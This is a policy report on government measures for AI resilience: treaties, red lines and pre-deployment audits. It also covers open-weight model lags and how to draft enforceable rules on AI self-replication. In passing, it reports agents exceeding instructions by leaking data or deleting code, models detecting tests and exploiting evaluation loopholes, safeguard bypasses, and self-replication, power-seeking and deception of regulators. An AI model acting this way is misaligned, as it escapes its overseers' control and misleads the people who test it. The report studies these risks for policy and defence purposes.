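# Government Action for Public Resilience to AI: Treaties, Red Lines and Pre-Deployment Audits

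## What governments are being asked to do

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to systems that operate outside anyone's control. Systemic risks include damage to labour markets and human autonomy. Some of these harms already occur, while others are uncertain but could be severe. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed.

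Three measures recur in proposals for government action. A government can join an international treaty that limits the development or use of AI, set red lines that no AI system or developer may cross, or require an independent safety audit of a model before the developer releases it. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) lists all three among the things governments should do to foster "public resilience". Anderson and Rainie, of the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, drew the list from a canvassing of experts.

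### Public resilience

Public resilience is a society's capacity to avoid, withstand and recover from harm that AI causes. Anderson and Rainie include avoidance, but not everybody does. Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of societal systems to "absorb, adapt to, and recover from shocks and harms", so it begins when the shock arrives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes resilience as a final pillar of risk management, needed particularly where prevention is difficult. If resilience excludes avoidance, a treaty that keeps anyone from building a dangerous system would have little to do with it.

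*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) also traces a tension in the older literature on disasters and communities between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adapting, which may mean changing it. For example, a bank copes with AI voice fraud if it refunds the victims but keeps identifying customers by voice, and adapts if it stops accepting a voice as proof of identity.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) gives officials a five-step framework for how AI leads to harm. Someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. What the paper calls capability-modifying interventions target the first two steps, changing which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their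 spread as given and reduces the resulting damage by avoiding the harmful use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the impact.

The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to a particular recipient. Suppose the criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages in bulk for the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for one and the criminal gains access to the company's confidential files. The later impact is the deaths that result when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which uses them to copy a weapon or learn its weak points.

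Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can make its staff's names and contact details hard to find, and the government can credibly threaten punishment. Defence applies when the messages arrive anyway. The company trains its staff to recognise them, installs tools that flag suspicious mail, and limits the most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. Remedy applies once the criminal has got in. If the company has planted false documents on its servers, the stolen files are worth less to the buyer. And since a buyer often needs know-how that no document contains, the government can make it less tempting for the company's engineers to work for the foreign state.

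A measure's category depends on the point in the chain where it takes effect. The company's false documents count as remedy, even though it has to plant them before any theft, because they take effect after the theft. The prospect of a court sentence counts as avoidance because it can deter a hacker before the event.

None of these steps changes the model itself. A treaty on AI development, a limit on what models may be able to do and an audit before release all act mainly on the first two links, so in this scheme they belong largely to capability modification. Bernardi and colleagues treat the two approaches as complements and say their paper should not be read as a case for neglecting controls on capability. In practice, the approaches also overlap. A red line that forbids a particular use and penalizes violations is an avoidance measure. If banks and hospitals are told that an audit has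 found a new hacking ability in a model, they have time to prepare.

Since AI keeps changing, a society has to adapt repeatedly. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of assessing the risks, comparing possible responses, putting some into practice and measuring whether they work. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep that cycle going. The United Kingdom has given part of this work to a standing team at its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team began with four harms: overreliance on AI in critical systems such as energy grids, emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. It maps where people use AI, studies who is vulnerable, builds monitoring systems and tests possible mitigations. It then produces risk assessments and policy proposals.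 Treaties, red lines and mandatory audits go further by placing duties on states and developers.

### The technical terms

Those duties mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers usually define the category by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. Compute is convenient for a law because a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model. But it is a proxy for ability, and the relation between the two changes. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of such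 falls, and better training methods account for the rest.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who has access. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. However, filters and access limits leave the ability in place, and people get round them. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an interim update in the same series, puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they have ten attempts.

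Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, for anyone to download. A small team can then cheaply remove many of the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The interim update estimates that open-weight models in late 2025 were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A regulator who discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model a week after its release has very few options left, which is one reason so many proposals put the examination before release.

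Developers sometimes use a model inside the company before releasing it to the public, for instance to write software or to help build the next model. A legal duty that starts at public release does not cover this earlier use, known as internal deployment.

### Treaties, red lines and audits

A treaty is a binding agreement in which states accept limits on their own conduct, usually because the others do too. The argument for an AI treaty is that a country imposing costly safety rules alone may see its developers lose ground to foreign rivals, and fear of this can lead every country to relax its rules, a pattern known as a race to the bottom. Some proposals would have states share evaluation methods and warnings. A more ambitious draft agreement aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability).

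A red line is a stated limit on AI's behavior, uses or capabilities. Crossing it is either forbidden outright or triggers a fixed response, such as a halt to deployment. In an essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues for red lines against mass biometric surveillance in public spaces, social scoring, and fully automated decisions in matters that require human judgment and due process. He argues that transparency cannot fix these practices, and that a clear prohibition also makes the rules plain to developers and regulators. Limits on capabilities differ from limits on use because they can apply to a model that nobody has yet misused. The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want governments to agree on such limits internationally.

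In a pre-deployment audit, an independent party examines a model and its developer's safety practices before the model goes into use. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland who works on MIT's AI Risk Repository, objects in the same collection that AI companies largely assess their own systems and that outside auditors cannot examine the model weights, training data or internal test results. He concedes that there is a reason to keep a dangerous model's weights secret, but he wants the law to require independent evaluation, as with medicines, whose makers may not approve their own drugs. Such requirements are starting to become law, for example in Illinois.

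The three measures depend on one another. For example, a red line might prohibit the release of any model that would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Unless someone decides how much help is substantial and devises an evaluation that detects it, developers can interpret the rule as they like. Someone also has to run the evaluation, and if the developer does, the company with the most to lose from a bad result is the one that reports it. Without a red line, an auditor can describe a danger, but no consequence follows.

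National borders set a further limit. If one country enforces the rule and its neighbour does not, a developer in the neighbouring country can publish the weights, and people everywhere can download them. A country with a large market can make foreign companies comply as a condition of selling there, so Noetel's claim that "Governance that stops at national borders will fail" is too sweeping. It holds much better for open-weight models, whose developers may sell nothing at all. Audits can face the same problem. Bernardi and colleagues mention reports from 2024 that the UK's institute had not obtained frontier models before release, partly because several countries' institutes found it hard to coordinate.

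A treaty needs limits precise enough for inspectors to check, so it depends on the same definitions and tests as a domestic red line. Weak tests therefore undermine both. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### The Elon University canvassing

The center invited more than 4,000 experts to its canvassing between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026, and some forwarded the link to others. In all, 386 people answered at least one question, and about 250 gave a written answer to an open question on resilience. Anderson and Rainie drew their recommendations from the written answers. Their recommendations for governments include treaties, red lines and independent pre-deployment audits, along with standards for watermarking AI output and tax reforms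 to discourage replacing workers.

Their summary reports that 45% of respondents expected people to be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient as AI's influence grows. The full results, in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, show that a narrow majority was more hopeful, with 10% expecting people to be very resilient and 43% somewhat resilient. The question was about how well "most people" would adjust to AI in everyday life, so a respondent could be quite confident of that and still expect an AI-assisted attack to shut down a power grid. Mike Linksvayer of the software platform GitHub, who took part in the survey, doubted that anyone can usefully measure people's resilience separately from the institutions around them.

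The sample was not random, and the center calls the exercise non-scientific. Experts who worry about AI may have been more willing to write an essay about it. Of the 269 respondents who gave a location, 62% were in North America. The percentages describe only the people who answered and can't be generalized to all experts or to the public. In July 2025 the center commissioned a survey of 1,005 US adults from a probability-based panel, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Elon University's *Poll* (2025) compared their answers with those from an earlier expert canvassing on the same questions. The public was considerably more negative than the experts about AI's effect on several human abilities, including curiosity and decision-making.

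None of the canvassing's published multiple-choice questions mentioned treaties, red lines or audits. Anderson and Rainie attribute their list of measures to "a share" of the experts and give no count, so readers cannot tell how many supported each one. The canvassing cannot show whether any of the three measures would work, but it is useful as a collection of arguments from named people, such as Rotenberg and Noetel, and as evidence that the proposals circulate well beyond specialists in AI safety.

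The list recommends red lines that are "enforceable or at least broadly adoptable", but these two aims can conflict. An enforceable red line has exact wording, a test, an authority that applies the test and a penalty, and each of those gives some government or company a reason to refuse. Drafters who want many signatures will be tempted to leave them out. Almost any state could sign a declaration that AI must never endanger humanity, but no court could apply it. A regulator could apply a ban on releasing models that exceed a set score on a named test of weapons knowledge, though probably in fewer countries. Rotenberg warns that without credible enforcement such frameworks risk becoming symbolic. The case for putting broad adoption first is that states may accept a shared norm and add the means of enforcing it later. Drafters have to decide which aim takes priority before they write anything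 else, because the definitions, the choice of test and the likely signatories all depend on it.

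## Choosing a measure: what each can prevent, and the case for adapting instead

The choice between a red line, an audit and a treaty depends mostly on whether the people who would cause the harm already have the AI they need, and whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards. A rule on releases can do a lot to limit harm from an ability that only a few unreleased models have, but it does nothing to stop criminals from using a voice-cloning program they downloaded last year.

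### Matching measures to harms

The risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon is the strongest reason to act on the model itself. A pathogen can spread to countries that had no part in the attack, and the deaths it causes are irreversible. Some developers already cannot rule out that their models would give such help, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, others are about to publish similarly capable models as open weights. A red line could forbid the release of any model that substantially helps a novice make such a weapon. An audit could measure that help with an uplift study, which compares how people perform with and without the model. A treaty could bind foreign developers, whose models would otherwise reach the same novices. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so a government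 can also make these harder to obtain, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

Automated cyberattack is harder to restrict because defenders need the same ability as attackers. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help defenders fix it or attackers exploit it, depending on who finds it first. The Singapore Consensus records that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A red line could keep such a model from the general public while software makers use it for repairs, and an audit could warn them that the ability is coming. A treaty would help only if it covered the countries where open-weight developers work, and governments that spy by hacking have a reason to stay out of it. Victims can often rebuild their systems from backups, but a patient may die while a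 hospital's computers are down.

An AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little human oversight) can cause harm without any attacker if it goes outside its instructions. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation RAND, collects news reports of agents that leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. The damage depends heavily on how much access the owner gave the agent. Auditors can check whether an agent ignores instructions in tests and whether operators can stop it, but they cannot test every company's set-up. Audits also come too late if they don't cover an agent's use inside the company that developed it. A red line can keep unsupervised agents away from the controls of a power grid. A treaty adds little against ordinary accidents, which mostly hurt the country that deployed the agent, but it matters more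 if a system could escape everyone's control and spread abroad.

The tools for mass impersonation are already in circulation. The Singapore Consensus attributes the steep rise in sexual deepfakes to open models that made video tools widely accessible, and to commercial providers without effective safeguards. Red lines and audits can constrain those providers, and a law can forbid the act itself, whatever tool the offender uses. Treaty partners can help with arrests, since fraudsters often work from abroad. But none of these measures can reach someone who runs an old open-weight model at home until the police find him, so a lot depends on how potential targets adapt, for example by banks no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity.

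The table assumes that a regulator has the legal power to act on what an audit finds.

| Harm | What a red line could stop | What an audit could stop | What a treaty could stop | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Release of new models that substantially help novices | Release of a model whose developer missed or played down the danger | Release in another member state of a model that one country has banned | Models already downloaded; information online; secret state programmes |
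| Automated cyberattack | Public release of models that can carry out a whole attack alone | Attacks on flaws that software makers repair after an early warning | Open-weight releases from member states | Attacks by states and from non-members; attacks built from harmless-looking requests |
| Agent acting outside its instructions | Unsupervised agents in critical systems | Deployment of agents that disobey in tests or that operators cannot stop | Development, in member states, of systems that nobody could control | Errors in a company's own set-up; behaviour that tests did not bring out; accidents between agents |
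| Mass impersonation | Commercial services that copy a face or voice without consent | Launch of products with weak consent checks | Safe havens for fraudsters in member states | Fraud with tools that run on the criminal's own computer |

### The argument against restricting access

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put the main defence against nearly every kind of misuse, including biological weapons, outside the model. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue against what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build or distribute models, export controls and bans on open weights.

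The case for adapting starts from the limits of safeguards inside a model. Whether an ability does harm depends on context, which the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, and the other steps of a phishing attack can look just as innocent. A model strict enough to refuse them all would be useless to honest people. The main defences therefore have to be downstream of the model, in mail filters, browsers and operating systems, which work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

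They also hold that governments cannot keep AI scarce for long. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Malicious actors will ignore licensing rules. Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are hard to build without enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck in AI. A government seriously trying to keep AI scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed ones, and the necessary restrictions would keep growing.

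If governments restrict access to AI, fewer companies supply the market. Many applications then depend on the same few models, and one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside those companies have the deep access that safety research needs. A country that relies on keeping an AI capability from attackers has few other defenses if someone steals the model weights or discovers a cheaper training method.

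The last premise is that restriction takes tools away from defenders. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. They still became mainly defensive tools, partly because software makers have better access to their own systems than intruders do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the change to AI to be smooth, but they think defenders can gain the advantage again if they have the same models as attackers and someone funds the work.

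Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prioritise resilience through defences where attacks land, early-warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. These measures help however AI develops. They treat promoting open-weight models separately, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever appeared. They recommend it with caution and want governments to be ready to change course.

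This argument is compatible with some of the measures in the table. The 2026 essay counts auditing among the things both camps support, and accepts that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose red lines that ban releasing a model because of its abilities, and treaties meant to keep those abilities scarce.

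### Irreversible harms and slow defences

Narayanan and Kapoor take their most reassuring examples from computer security, where the losses were small enough for society to learn from them. They acknowledge a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites, before better software and practices restored the balance. A comparable period in biology would mean epidemics. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whatever works against bioterrorism today will also work when the terrorist uses AI. That may be true, but it doesn't make today's defences good enough, and they themselves mention the long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics.

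Defences also take time to build. Those that now stop most phishing developed over decades. The 2026 essay concedes that the US government's work on resilience has been underwhelming, and blames a political system with too many points at which someone can block action. Funding is also short. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants worth up to £4 million for safeguarding societal systems, whereas private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes it will support. There is also little evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI, since the examples come largely from older kinds of disaster. An official who chooses resilience over restrictions is therefore relying on defences, some of which don't exist yet and most of which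 haven't been tested against AI.

The 2026 essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because some of its abilities surprise even the developers. It is hard to prepare a specific defence against an ability nobody expected. One common test for open-weight releases measures how much risk a release adds to what is already available, but Bengio and colleagues warn that each release in a series can pass this test while the total risk grows substantially.

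Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's factual claims look weaker than the rest. They claim that organisations trust an AI system with important tasks only after it has performed well on minor ones. But Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of companies that use AI already made at least moderate use of agents, while only one in five had a mature way of governing them. They also claim that AI has no physical bottleneck, but training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the Singapore Consensus treats monitoring this hardware as a possible way to check compliance, even across borders.

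*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects their comparison with earlier technologies but agrees that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country must not slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. So the policy disagreement is only partly about how powerful AI will become, and much of it is about how long a restriction stays effective and whether anyone uses the delay.

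### Combining prevention with resilience

Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as a further layer behind technical safeguards and companies' own risk management, so that society does not depend on any single measure. Their chapter on resilience lists third-party audits, DNA screening and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) among the measures that resist a shock before it arrives. If an intruder gets in anyway, separated networks keep the damage from spreading and offline backups let the victim rebuild without paying a ransom.

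These layers can depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, airports in New York reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with excellent backups can still be disrupted if its electricity supplier has none.

The Singapore Consensus added its resilience pillar in 2026, after a year of growing misuse and malfunctions, and kept its older pillars of risk assessment, safer development and control. It also says that researchers had known for years how to avoid some of the year's prominent incidents, but market incentives were too weak to make companies do it. Those weak incentives are an argument for binding rules as much as for better defences.

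Jackson argues for resilience on the grounds of national competition. He draws on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices are. If AI agents cause many such accidents, a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the damage. A country that adopts AI later but handles the accidents better could then overtake the one that was first. This might persuade a government that regards safety rules as a handicap in a race. However, Jackson bases the case on hypothetical futures between abundance and catastrophe, and assumes large benefits from AI in all of them. His argument gives little guidance on a harm like an engineered pandemic, where the first task is prevention.

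### How much time a national rule gives

If only one country forbids the release of closed models with a dangerous hacking ability, attackers can still get that ability once an open-weight model offers it. The rule can therefore delay them by at most the lag between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

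Individual models can be further behind. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. That falls between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), released eight and a half months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. This puts Kimi K2.6 between five and eight and a half months behind, though the margins of error are wide.

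Other evidence suggests that the lag may be longer than the headline figure of four months. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. Open models may take even longer to catch up on the hardest attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 did better than any other open-weight model but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

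The trend is unclear because Epoch AI's general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's cyber gap narrowed. An official would be wise to plan for a four-month gap and not count on a longer one.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a closed model on 1 January. Auditors find that it can break into the software that runs hospital networks, and the regulator forbids the release. An equivalent open-weight model appears on 1 May if the lag behind closed models is four months, or on 1 August if it is seven. For illustration, we can assume that the software's makers need six weeks after a warning to write and test a fix, and that a well-run hospital then needs two months to install it and a badly run one needs five.

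| Date of the warning | Well-run hospital is safe by | Badly run hospital is safe by | If the lag is four months | If the lag is seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November, two months before the planned release | Mid-February | Mid-May | Badly run hospital exposed for two weeks | Both safe in time |
| 1 January, when the ban begins | Mid-April | Mid-July | Badly run hospital exposed for two and a half months | Both safe in time |
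| 1 March, after two months of deliberation | Mid-June | Mid-September | Both exposed, for six weeks and four and a half months | Badly run hospital exposed for six weeks |

In this example, a warning two months earlier helps the hospitals as much as a lag two months longer. The regulator can get the warning out sooner by having auditors start early and passing on what they find at once, but it has little influence over developers abroad. The ban also has to let trusted defenders use the model, because software makers need it to find the flaws.

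Four months is enough to patch widely used programs, make backups and separate the most sensitive networks, at least for organisations that have the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor single out schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and suggest testing their security with the help of AI and rewarding experts who report flaws. A government can find out beforehand which of them will be slow to patch. The indicators in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* include how quickly organisations install patches. A trial of the framework on Australia pointed to possible gaps in cybersecurity practice across government, in health stockpiles and in the screening of chemical and biological purchases, but there was no baseline for judging how much preparation was enough.

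Biological defences take longer to put in place. In four months, a government might order domestic DNA suppliers to screen their customers, if existing law allows it, but it is unlikely to fill a vaccine stockpile or persuade suppliers in every other country to screen theirs. A lag of a few months is therefore too short for this harm, which is the main reason to seek rules that also cover open-weight models and foreign developers.

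A ban's effect also depends on which country imposes it. The highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's table come from American companies, and most of the strong open-weight ones are Chinese. An American ban on closed releases would delay access worldwide by about four months, but a European ban would do so only if American developers withheld the model everywhere to keep their European customers. Once an equivalent open-weight model is out, the ban no longer keeps the ability from attackers, though it still keeps the original model from some defenders. A national ban therefore needs a review date, and on these figures the first review should come about four months after the ban begins.

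## Writing a red line that can be enforced

The regulator in the hospital example could forbid the release only if a law already specified which models it may stop and on what evidence. Most published red lines only name a danger and leave open who has to do what.

### Four kinds of red line

A red line can limit what people do with AI, what an AI system does, what it is able to do, or how a developer builds it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses only two categories, uses and behaviours, and counts abilities as behaviours. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched in September 2025, do the same. Enforcement needs a separate category for abilities, because a regulator can test for an ability before anything has gone wrong but can prove a behaviour only once the system has shown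 it.

| Limit on | Example | Who can break it | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No social scoring with AI | The company, public body or person using the system | Contracts, system logs, testimony from the people affected |
| Behaviour | No AI system may pose as a human | The system commits the act, so the law has to name a developer or operator who answers for it | Records of what the system did, in a test or in real use |
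| Capability | No release of a model that substantially helps novices make a biological weapon | The developer that releases it | Test results |
| Development | No development of superintelligence until it is safe | The developer, or a state with its own programme | Training records, chip purchases, power use, reports from insiders |

Limits on use are closest to ordinary law, because a person or an organisation commits the act. They can still be hard to enforce. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and the organisers of the Global Call cite this as an existing red line. But neither country lets the other inspect its command systems.

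The OECD.AI post uses surveillance to show how a ban on AI behaviour differs from a ban on use. A ban on use forbids a city from using AI to monitor its streets, though the software could still do it. A ban on behaviour requires developers to build systems that refuse to carry out surveillance, even when a homeowner asks an AI agent to watch the road outside for burglars. A ban on behaviour also stops people who would ignore the law, but it blocks some harmless uses.

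A developer can cross a capability line without meaning to. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a model that fails the test may still have it. Limits on development apply earliest and rely on the most indirect evidence. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) quotes an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and "has public buy-in". Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so a drafter would have to limit something measurable instead, such as training compute, and decide what counts as public buy-in.

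### The main lists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China and the West. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), produced at a meeting in Beijing, sets five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, take actions to "unduly" increase its power, or "substantially" help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. It also should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious" financial losses, or to mislead its designers or regulators "consistently" about whether it might cross the other lines. The fifth line protects the tests that the other four depend on.

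Of the five lines, only the one on copying doesn't depend on a word that a court would have to interpret. According to the OECD.AI post, copying is easier to define than power-seeking because it consists of identifiable actions with an identifiable result, whereas an AI system that acquires more computing power may just be doing its job efficiently. The post recommends describing one case that is clearly acceptable and one that clearly isn't, then working through examples until little ambiguity remains between them.

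The scientists also proposed how to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have to use rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof to show that their systems will not cross a line.

How strictly a government applies this burden of proof matters as much as the list itself. The OECD.AI post says that developers of current language models probably cannot show that their systems will stay within a red line. Developers don't understand the models' inner workings well enough, and people keep finding prompts that get round the safeguards. The post accepts that developers would therefore have to find a safer design first, just as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove a very low probability of failure before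 starting it. But nuclear engineers can calculate that probability from components they have tested separately, and there is no comparable method for a language model. A red line on behaviour, if applied this strictly, would effectively ban most of today's frontier models. A government that wants to keep those models on the market has to accept weaker proof, such as a passed test, and some risk that the test missed something.

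Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the Global Call. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, and so has the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The signatories ask for an international agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers give examples of red lines but endorse none, and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. They report that the same six subjects came up at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Even governments that share a worry about cyberattack may disagree about which model is too dangerous to release.

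Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans social scoring, manipulation that people cannot perceive, exploiting vulnerable groups, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, and most police use of live facial recognition in public places. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amendment adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

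Article 5 covers both selling and using a prohibited system, so the supplier and the customer can each break it. The bans have conditions. Manipulation is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and police may use live facial recognition to search for a kidnapped child. With these conditions, a court knows what to look for. However, Article 5 is almost entirely about uses, so a model's ability to copy itself across the internet would not in itself be a breach.

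### What governments have done about the 2026 deadline

The Global Call demands a finished agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers also suggest more modest next steps, in which, by the same date, either the UN General Assembly would welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty. By late November 2026 governments had not reached the agreement, and none of that autumn's main international texts included either of these smaller steps.

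The closest to an enforceable red line was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), 21 countries and the European Commission support it. The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, and ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Such a threshold would be a red line with a fixed response, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds.

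On 9 November six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising common methods of evaluation and independent testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA complained it lacks enforcement power. The published copies also differ on verification, which matters for enforcement. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the results that the signatories consider urgent, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it from the same sentence.

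UN officials have continued to press for action. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for common safety limits in September, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. His timetable runs to late 2027, well past the Global Call's deadline. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the organisers had hoped would define red lines at its first session in July, will not meet again until 2027, according to Donmez's *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026).

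The larger obstacle is that neither the United States nor China has signed the September call or the Paris Call. When the Global Call appeared, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* called it unlikely that either country would slow down to enact red lines. A year later, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China's position is less clear, since its representative urged the Security Council that same month to accept limits and close cooperation. Autonomous weapons, one of the six subjects from the workshops, have their own negotiations, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback in them.

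### One rule in three versions

Self-replication is a good subject for a worked example, because it appears on both the IDAIS list and the Global Call's list of samples. The fear is that an AI system could spread copies of itself to computers its owners don't control, after which nobody could switch it off. The shortest version of the rule is:

> AI must not copy itself.

This red line does not specify anyone a court could fine. It also forbids the ordinary practice of cloud services automatically starting more copies of a model when demand rises. And it does not cover an AI system that trains a different model as capable as itself.

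The second version stays close to the Global Call's sample line:

> No developer may develop or release an AI system that is capable of replicating itself without explicit human authorisation.

The rule now identifies a defendant and lets the regulator act before any harm occurs, but the word "capable" is ambiguous. Any AI agent that can type commands can copy a file, so whether it can copy itself depends largely on whether it can reach the file that holds its weights. A prosecutor could therefore claim that every good programming agent breaks the rule, while a developer with well-guarded weights could claim that all its models comply. The developer could also argue that its model replicates only when a user tells it to, which would make a criminal's order count as human authorisation. Yet scientists who build a replicating system to study it would clearly break the rule.

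A third version names the actor, the act, the test, the exception for research and the consequence. Its numbers are only illustrations.

> 1. The developer of a frontier model must not release it, or connect it to outside networks for the developer's own work, unless the model has passed the replication test.
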